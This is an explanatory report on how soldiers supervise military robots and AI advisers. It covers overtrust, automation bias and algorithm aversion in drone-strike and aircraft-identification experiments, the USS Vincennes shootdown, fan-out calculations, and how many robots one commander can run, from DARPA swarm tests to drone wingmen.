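Attachment may also be weaker in today's wars, where some operators have little time to get fond of a robot before losing it. Carpenter found that people who had spent a long time with a robot were more likely to name it. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, a robot-unit commander told Mukhina (2026) that ground robots near the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four.

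### Robots that look human

The robots Carpenter studied looked nothing like people, so soldiers can evidently become attached to a robot without a face or legs. That leaves open whether a human-like body would strengthen the attachment or make people trust a robot too much.

The evidence on trust is limited. The 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues gave mixed results for attributes such as a robot's personality. De Melo and Terada cite an experiment in which people thought a computer gave better advice when its on-screen face was of their own race. This suggests that appearance can raise trust with no change in the quality of the advice, but the experiment tested a face on a screen rather than a robot's body. Simulated drone-strike experiments, covered in the next section, also varied a robot's appearance.

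Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach warn in *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) that a human-like shape may suggest abilities that a robot lacks. Their experiment didn't vary shape, but it shows how easily overtrust develops without this cue. They asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day the participants chose between an enjoyable outing and a dull trip to check on the feeding. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row. By then, participants trusted it more and checked less. Other users' reports and a demonstration of the robot's skill had little lasting effect compared with the participants' own experience.

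Armies have practical reasons to want robots with human-like bodies. Legs can climb stairs, and hands can open doors and use tools made for people. When Carpenter's interviewees imagined better robots, they asked for human-like hands and better vision and hearing, which would help them do the job from a distance. But legs create a balance problem that tracks don't have. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a walking robot must stay upright even when its connection drops, and that a late control signal can make it fall over.

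Human-shaped robots are still very rare in war. A San Francisco company sent two to the Ukrainian front for reconnaissance, according to *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026). *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) suggests that more human-like machines might encourage empathy and cooperation. Its experiments showed people only a picture of a robot, and it leaves this idea for future work. More empathy might be a disadvantage for soldiers, since the main reason to send a robot towards a bomb is that losing it matters less than losing a person.

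### Teammates or tools

Researchers and soldiers disagree about whether to call such machines teammates, partly because they have different machines in mind. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts a machine as a teammate if it has its own role, works interdependently with people towards a common goal and has a significant degree of agency. The software pilot meets this definition but a bomb-disposal robot steered with a joystick does not, which helps explain why its operators call it a tool.

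The best argument for the word "teammate" is that it directs attention to how people and machines work together. Engineers who tested the software pilot only as a flying tool would have approved it for its average of 889, but its weaknesses appeared when it had to exchange information with two people. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal version of the study, that software could become a full member of a team but that its teamwork has to improve first. On this view, an army should train soldiers and robots together, and a supervisor should expect the robot to send her the information she needs without being asked.

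Those who prefer "tool" can point out that robots are expendable, which one of Carpenter's interviewees called "the reason why we're using robots". Soldiers accept danger for their teammates, and nobody should want them to do so for a machine. A robot also can't answer for its mistakes. If the squad leader thinks of it as a colleague who is responsible for its own room markings, she may feel less need to check them. Someone using a tool expects to learn its limits and to answer for the result. But a squad leader who sees the robot as a tool may ignore its warning because she doesn't expect a tool to notice anything she has missed.

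Both arguments assume that the label changes how people behave, and the evidence for that is mixed. In another of Cooke's experiments, a human flew the drone in all 20 crews, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was software. Members of those crews rated the pilot more highly and were keener to work with the same pilot again. They also sent more suggestions (696 compared with 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a need to control automation, although the difference could be due to chance. The two groups performed almost identically. Most of the misled members later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question may have prompted that answer.

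For supervision, it is sensible to design and test the robot's communication as if it were a teammate, but to treat it as a tool when deciding who takes a risk and who answers for an error. Calling a robot a teammate need not mean checking it less. The bomb-disposal personnel Carpenter interviewed trusted each other with their lives, yet they described a procedure aloud to their teammates before attempting it. When a team came back from a job, the others questioned what it had done and looked for risks it had missed.

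## Following wrong machine advice and rejecting right advice

A supervisor may accept a robot's output without checking it as carefully as she should, which is called automation bias, or reject it even though it is more reliable than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output, as when the squad leader sends soldiers into the back room because the robot marked it clear. In an error of omission, which is more likely during a long, quiet watch, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The squad leader would make this error if one of her drones filmed a gunman on a balcony, its software didn't recognise him, and she missed him because she was waiting for an alert instead of looking at the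 video.

Algorithm aversion is harder to spot from a single decision. If a soldier ignores a robot's correct warning about a tripwire, she may be averse to the robot or have had good reason to doubt that warning. To call it aversion, an observer needs to know how often the robot is right about tripwires and how often she is.

### Why curing one error can cause the other

If an army tells its soldiers to be more suspicious of machines to reduce automation bias, they can end up rejecting more right advice. If it reassures them to reduce aversion, they can end up following more wrong advice.

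In the earlier example, a robot marks 100 rooms and gets 10 wrong. The squad leader has some evidence of her own about each room, such as a glimpse of video, and overrules the robot when a marking looks doubtful enough. The table uses the signal detection model from the research on displays. Her sensitivity (d′) is 1.5 in the first three rows and 2.5 in the last.

| Supervisor | Wrong markings accepted, of 10 | Right markings overruled, of 90 |
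|---|---|---|
| Overrules only when very doubtful | 6 | 4 |
| Overrules when fairly doubtful | 2 | 20 |
| Overrules at the slightest doubt | 1 | 45 |
| Fairly doubtful, with better evidence | 2 | 4 |

The first three rows differ only in how readily she overrules the markings. In the third row, she follows five fewer wrong markings than in the first but rejects 41 more right ones. That may be worthwhile if every wrongly marked room has a gunman in it and her soldiers have time to search 41 extra rooms. Only the last row is better than the first in one column and no worse in the other, and it requires better evidence, such as a clear picture of the room.

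### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine whose advice is worthless. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers showed everyone pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike. They also said that civilians would die if an enemy was spared, so participants could not treat refusing to fire as the safe choice.

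The robot introduced itself as fallible. In fact it disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults, online |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
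| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time. The fall in accuracy therefore applies only to the half of the rounds where it disagreed, and was roughly half as large over all 12. The figures from the second experiment also seem inconsistent. If people had reversed 67.3% of their answers, whether right or wrong, accuracy would have dropped to about 45%. The actual fall to 41.3% implies they reversed right answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. Both could be true if people happened to start out more accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

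The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, some students sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a screen, and both groups deferred to it equally. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications with the humanoid, 68.9% with a plain device with cameras that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with the same device when it gave its opinion in a text box. Conversation may therefore have raised the reversal rate by three or four percentage points.

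Uncertainty mattered much more. In the first experiment, people who reversed an answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, while those who kept their answer had rated it at 66. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Switching is sensible for someone who believes the robot is better at the task. The mistake was believing this without having seen any evidence that the robot was good at it.

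People were more reluctant to change a judgment from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Wrong advice to kill may therefore be somewhat less persuasive than wrong advice to hold fire.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often soldiers would give way. The participants were civilians with no relevant training, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real targeting and was not particularly stressful. It was a memory test, so participants could not check the symbols once they had disappeared, whereas a squad leader can usually look at the video again or send a soldier to the door. Participants also didn't learn after each round who had been right, so they had less chance to discover that the robot was guessing. In combat, too, soldiers may learn the truth about a target late or never. The experiments are most relevant to a supervisor who is unsure, can't check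 and has no record of the machine's past performance.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice they can sometimes check. It surveyed 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

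Respondents switched in 23% of rounds with a recommendation. This rate is much lower than Holbrook's figures, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, when people have little reason to switch. If the advice contradicted them in half of the rounds, they may have switched in up to 46% of those rounds. They had also averaged only 53% during practice, where guessing would score 50%, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers.

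Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points (standard error 0.4). Each practice round a person got right lowered switching by 1.1 points (standard error 0.2). Both effects are statistically significant but small.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to be in between. In the article's best-known result, their model predicts that switching rises from 20% among those with the least background in AI to 25% in the middle, then falls to 16% among those with the most.

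The data support the rise in switching better than the fall. In the model, switching starts to decline at a score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The prediction of 16% seems to belong to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the published coefficients give a prediction between 19% and 20%, about the same as for people with no background. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because good advice should lead people to change wrong answers to right ones.

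Job experience does not reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists tended to follow an AI system more, and a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, researchers gave the same aircraft task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

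| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| Answers switched, according to the article's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Answers switched, according to its tables | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, adjusted estimate (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of switching rates differ by about a factor of two, and the article does not explain why. In both sets, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public.

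The cadets were also less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from an algorithm. Their odds of doing so were 0.39 times the public's (95% interval about 0.19 to 0.81). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 such errors. The adjusted figures take account of age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. They are higher than the unadjusted percentages mainly because they count only rounds with wrong advice, while the unadjusted percentages appear to count all the easier rounds with AI advice.

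The figures for rejecting right advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easier rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person. That should have left about 780 rounds for the public and 260 for the cadets, but the percentages are based on 1,592 and 516, about twice as many. These totals match the numbers of easier rounds with any AI advice, including advice that agreed with the person. If so, the figures count people as "rejecting" right advice when they were right, the algorithm agreed and they kept their answer. The similar rates for the two groups would then be very weak evidence about aversion.

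The word "aversion" also fits the task badly. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions, so the algorithm did no better than chance. Cadets who scored 77% in practice had good reason to prefer their own judgement.

This leaves open whether the cadets judged advice better or just stuck to their answers. They switched less in general, which by itself would reduce their errors of commission. They did show some sign of discernment, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still being tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished the two. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the testing is honest, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the adviser gave both right and wrong advice under either label.

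Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training for the cadets' better evaluation of AI, but the study can't show that training was the cause because it compared cadets with the public, not trained cadets with untrained ones. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, 59% of the cadets had a technical education compared with 36% of the public, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start. Statistical adjustment for performance in five practice rounds can't remove all of that advantage. The measure of AI background, which training should improve, also did not predict who followed wrong advice. An army could test the effect of training by randomly choosing which cadets take it first and giving both groups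 the task before the second group starts training.

Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets are probably not representative of the average member of the military. Sergeants supervising robots in the field are older, have different training, and would make these decisions under threat. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

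### Correct data ignored on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on automation often cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system, AEGIS, rightly labelled the plane as civilian and the crew refused to believe it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give a similar account.

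The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports a narrower claim. In it, Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, notes that AEGIS was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to do that, but the system recorded the facts they needed. Its data show that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting the code the airport had assigned to it.

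The mistake began when an operator believed a reading from his equipment. Soon after take-off, it briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had pointed the equipment at the airport, which military aircraft also used, and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, so it may have picked up another plane. He announced a possible F-14, and the label spread through the control room, although the code never reappeared.

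About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this with growing urgency, eventually yelling, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The investigation's medical advisers suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. After the missiles hit, the crew reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, but AEGIS had shown it above 12,000 feet and climbing.

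The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the false report without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this. The captain was directing the gun battle at the time and had less than a minute for the final decision. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude.

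Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crowe thought it probably had not determined the decision, since the aircraft was approaching and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. The errors continued after the battle, when Crowe himself initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

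There is little sign that the crew distrusted AEGIS, as "aversion" would suggest, although they clearly did not use correct information from it. They trusted one stray reading too much and then stopped looking at the others. A single decision can therefore involve both following wrong information and neglecting correct information, and telling this crew to trust the machine more would not have helped them decide which reading to believe. In 2003, crews of the Army's Patriot missile system accepted wrong identifications and shot down friendly aircraft.

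### Remedies at the moment of decision

Armies could ask a supervisor to decide before seeing the machine's advice, show her the machine's confidence estimate, let her practise on cases where the machine is wrong, or require a second person to agree. No strong evidence from soldiers supports any of these measures.

Deciding first makes people look at the evidence before the machine's answer can influence them. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think analytically reduced overreliance on AI. But participants in the drone-strike and aircraft experiments all decided first, and in the drone-strike task most still gave way when the robot disagreed. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so perhaps even more people would have given way without deciding first. The meal planners could reason about the food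 in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the evidence. Deciding first is therefore most promising when supervisors can go back to the evidence after a disagreement. It also takes time, so they might reserve it for rooms where a mistake could kill someone.

Showing a machine's confidence is quick, but its value depends on how well the displayed confidence predicts the machine's errors. The cadets responded to a description of past testing even though it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the Australian experiments on transparency, accurate confidence labels made people less likely to catch the wrong recommendations marked "highly confident". A robot that can't see behind the blankets, and so reports with high confidence that the room is empty, would produce this kind of error. A warning tied to the situation, such as "view blocked", gives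 the supervisor something to check.

The evidence that practising with machine errors helps is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, apparently because seeing failures keeps people checking. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of people working with AI that performs well, moderately or badly, and reports that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from its mistakes. Neither source shows that practice solves the problem. Practice could also do harm if the training robot fails far more often than the real one, because soldiers would learn to overrule correct markings. Training should teach soldiers where the robot fails, by planting realistic errors among many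 correct markings and revealing the answers afterwards.

A second supervisor helps only if that person judges independently. Suppose two supervisors each catch 70% of a robot's wrong markings and overrule 10% of its right ones. If they judge independently and either can overrule the robot, they catch 91% of the wrong markings but also overrule 19% of the right ones. If the second supervisor hears only the first one's conclusion, the gain may be close to zero. On the Vincennes, three others supported the false report that the aircraft was descending, and the investigation could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. In the aircraft experiment, both cadets and members of the public changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an algorithm, so a mistaken colleague can be about as persuasive as a mistaken machine.

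Of these remedies, an independent look at the original evidence seems best for decisions that could kill, although the support for it comes more from reasoning and one disaster than from experiments. The squad leader could show a second soldier the robot's picture of the back room, without the word "clear", and ask what might be under the blankets.

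## How many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor who looks at a robot's picture before accepting its marking spends a few seconds on that robot, so she has less time for each one as the number of robots grows. Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise range from one to more than a hundred, depending on what the robots can do alone, what else the supervisor is doing, and who else is helping.

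### Fan-out

Fan-out is the estimated number of robots one person can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) calculates it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably well unattended, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

Suppose each of the squad leader's robots searches well for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of her attention. While the first robot works alone, she has time to help 60 / 15 = 4 others before it needs her again. Together with the first, that makes five:

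FO = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

Each robot takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of her time. Five robots would therefore take all of it, which matches the earlier answer, leaving her no time to look up from her tablet. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard she could manage three of these robots, which would take 60% of her time, but not four.

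Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can leave a robot alone for longer if it drives more slowly. They also imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would use up the time saved.

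The following year, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measured how many robots people kept moving. Volunteers raced to find 10 targets in a simulated maze with 18 robots, and the researchers offered prizes to encourage them to try. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 moving. With robots that could plan a way round nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 moving, and 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. When the simplest robots drove at high speed, the average fell to 0.9. A number measured on an open training area may therefore be far too high for rubble.

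Trust also affects how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this gave figures that were much too high. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them to solve problems. The simulated robots never crashed or fell into holes, so people could safely leave them alone for longer than they could leave real robots.

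Interaction time can also grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. A supervisor with more robots has more to choose from and more to remember.

The formula assumes that all the robots are alike, but the squad leader has a tracked robot and two drones. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students supervised automated systems either one at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks. Supervising two at once raised their workload from 40 to 48 out of 100 and lowered their self-rated situation awareness from 25 to 17 points. Awareness with two systems was lower when one assigned vehicles and the other steered a ship than when both did the same job. The experiment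 is small, but it suggests that three different machines are harder to supervise than three of the same kind.

### Waiting for attention

The basic formula works only if each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with another. In practice two robots can get stuck together, or one can get stuck without her noticing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time that robots spend waiting (WT). If the squad leader's robots wait 15 seconds on average, her fan-out drops from five to three:

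FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

They present this as an upper limit rather than a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. One difficulty in using it is that waiting time itself depends on the number of robots. A standard queueing calculation shows how, if both times vary at random around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds and the squad leader notices every problem at once:

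| Robots | Average wait | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 s | 2.2 |
| 5 | 19 s | 3.2 |
| 8 | 49 s | 3.9 |

Each 15 seconds of an operator's attention produces 60 seconds of robot work, so she can keep at most four robots working on average, however many she has. Going from five robots to eight adds less than one working robot and more than doubles the time a robot waits for her attention.

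Even this estimate is optimistic for combat, where robots often fail for a shared reason, such as smoke that blinds them all or a jammer that cuts all their links. If five robots need help at once, the last one waits a minute even if the supervisor works without a pause.

A robot can wait longer when its supervisor hasn't noticed a problem than when it is queuing for the supervisor's attention. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the person had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. For example, people forgot to arm and fire, leaving drones circling over a target, or let drones fly into dangerous areas. Such lapses caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

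When the researchers put the measured waiting times into their formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop was for software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People using it spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and missed drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about which software is best, but it shows how a feature meant to help can distract people from the drones.

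Busy supervisors are also slower to notice problems. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that vehicles waited longer for attention when the supervisor was busier, and that their simulation matched real results better when it included this effect. An extra robot can therefore lengthen the queue and make the supervisor more likely to overlook a problem. Supervisors also miss faults when they have too little to do, because they get bored.

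Robots now need much less help with some tasks than those in the early experiments. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practising four tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush needed 21 to 45 seconds of human help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would take 8.5% to 30.8% of one person's time, and the basic fan-out formula would allow one person to supervise at least 33. But, as the paper notes, these averages don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits. A laboratory robot can usually wait for help, but a robot that stops in a doorway during an assault may block the soldiers behind it.

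### Plays and delegation

If a supervisor commands each robot separately, her work grows in proportion to their number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how giving one command to several robots reduces the time spent interacting with each, and cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots.

Suppose the squad leader needs 15 seconds to send five robots to search a building together. That is 3 seconds per robot, so with a neglect time of 60 seconds her fan-out rises from 5 to 21. If two of the five get stuck each time and each needs 15 seconds of individual help, the total is 45 seconds, or 9 per robot, and her fan-out falls to between 7 and 8. Once group commands work well, the number of robots she can supervise depends mostly on how often they get stuck.

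A prepared group manoeuvre of this kind is called a play. The supervisor orders it with one command and the robots carry it out themselves. The term comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players already know their parts. *Delegation Architectures*, a 2005 workshop paper by Miller, describes software that lets a commander plan drone missions this way. She might choose "Airfield Denial", then mark the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The play already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and it may also include suppressing air defences first. The software can choose the aircraft and routes or let her choose them. If the target is too far away for the fuel available, the software reports that the plan won't work.

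A commander could produce a usable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, but she could also specify much more, down to whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out. This flexibility matters because she may trust the software to choose a route over open country but want to set the route near a village herself.

Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, which a squad leader might use like this in a building search:

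| What the supervisor gives | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | "Find out whether anyone is in the building." |
| A full or partial plan | "Search the ground floor, then the upper floor." |
| Something to avoid | "Stay out of the courtyard." |
| Something to include | "Keep one drone watching the back door." |
| Priorities | "Watching the back door matters more than finishing quickly." |

Priorities are useful when nobody can foresee what will happen. If a drone watching a door runs low on battery, the software can pull another from a search without asking the supervisor. The prototype for planning drone missions handled only plans and things to include, so supporting the full range of instructions was still an aim in 2005.

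*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in a game of capture the flag. People supervised up to eight simulated robots using plays, individual route points or both, against an opponent with the same number of robots. The paper reported that the flexible interface improved performance.

With delegation, the supervisor steers less and plans more, much of it before the mission. During the mission she handles the cases that the software can't. These are likely to be harder than average, and she comes to each one after attending to something else. The fan-out formula includes the time she takes to solve them but not the hours she spent preparing the plays. A mistake in a play also affects more robots than a mistake in steering, because if she marks the wrong building, all five go there.

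### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known test of plays with real machines was the final exercise of a swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two trained commanders from one of the teams and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

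The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model that the commander could turn, enlarge and look inside. Icons showed each robot's type, battery level and current task. The commander could use two hand controllers to point at a building and order the swarm to survey it. Software then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and each robot planned its own route. Drones that ran low on battery could swap places with others.

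The team also prepared a mission plan in advance, which appeared above the model as a tree of tasks. The commander could start a whole phase with one signal. The robots typically looked for information around the town, then located an important target and secured it. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander's job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

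Whenever a single commander deployed more than 100 vehicles, the total included simulated ones. On 16 November the team set out 91 real robots, and one commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not all at the same time. Two days later the team set out 140 real robots and added 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared the work and deployed a total of 110 vehicles.

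#### What the workload estimate measured

An algorithm estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Its score combined five components: thinking, seeing, listening, speaking and physical effort. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, or 3.1% (the article incorrectly gives 3.2%). Four of those shifts used only simulated vehicles because rain had forced the team into a hotel conference room.

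The estimate is reported to a decimal place but is much less precise than that. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The visual part of the score therefore could not rise when the commander had more to look at, although one of the two commanders considered seeing the biggest part of the work. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had. On the other hand, the algorithm probably overestimated physical effort, because stress also raises heart rate and breathing.

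These errors could push the total up or down, so the timing of overload is more useful. On 16 November, important visitors were watching, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. While most of the visitors were there, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. After the mass launch, robots blocked each other's paths. The commander had to free them, work out which ones the simulated enemy had knocked out, and create new tasks for the rest.

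The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the team had launched only two real drones, to test the wind. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to accept orders. This overload had little to do with the size of the swarm, and a supervisor with three robots and a broken network might be just as overloaded.

The commanders' accounts also suggest that the number of robots was not the main problem. Both found it hard work to select vehicles one by one when they couldn't rely on the software to choose. One had to launch only simulated drones from a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people working there. The same commander recalled that position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and said, "We were flying blind." Questions and requests from colleagues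 added to the workload. Starting a prepared phase took little work but caused a lot of anxiety.

Oregon State University stresses that the commanders were overloaded for only a few minutes at a time and completed their missions. A commander in a training town can recover from four minutes of overload, but in combat a squad leader may need to make her most important decision during that time.

#### What the exercise left out

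Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians, bombs and useful information. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its number and put the right icon on the commander's map. Real targets, such as a man hidden under blankets, carry no tags. With the tags, the commanders had little need to question what the robots had identified, the task that gives the squad leader most trouble. The commanders also had no live video to check, because it had been of little use over the available links in earlier exercises. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might raise workload.

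The study measured the commanders' workload but didn't test how well they caught errors. Nobody planted wrong identifications and counted how many the commanders corrected. Even a commander who accepted every icon without looking could have had a comfortable workload score.

Conditions were favorable in other ways too. The simulated enemy could disable robots but did not use decoys or jam the network, although the network often failed anyway. The two commanders worked in a dedicated room and were not under fire. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show that experts can direct a large swarm through a prepared mission. A newly trained sergeant facing a real enemy could probably supervise far fewer robots, but the number is still unknown.

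### Drone wingmen

Fighter pilots already have a demanding job before they supervise any drones. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly with its crewed fighters. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that two designs, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, are in production. The Air Force expects the first jets to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air, and most work on the controls so far has gone into touchscreen tablets in the cockpit.

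The Air Force has not made clear how many drones it expects each person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. If each drone flies alone for two minutes and then needs 10 seconds of the pilot's attention, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 13, but it leaves no time for her to fly her own aircraft or avoid a missile. Three drones would take 23% of her time and eight would take 62%. If her other tasks take half of her attention, she can manage three drones but not eight.

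In test flights, F-35s have flown in formation with both drone designs, and an F-22 pilot has controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. These flights show that the aircraft can fly together and that a pilot can send orders to a drone. To support a ratio of eight drones to one pilot, the Air Force would still have to show that a pilot can supervise all eight while fighting and notice when one makes a mistake.

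Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, said on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already "literally overwhelming" operators in real time. Cropsey warned that connecting all the new sensors could end up "drowning people in the data", and wants controls as intuitive as a phone's, however complex the system behind them.

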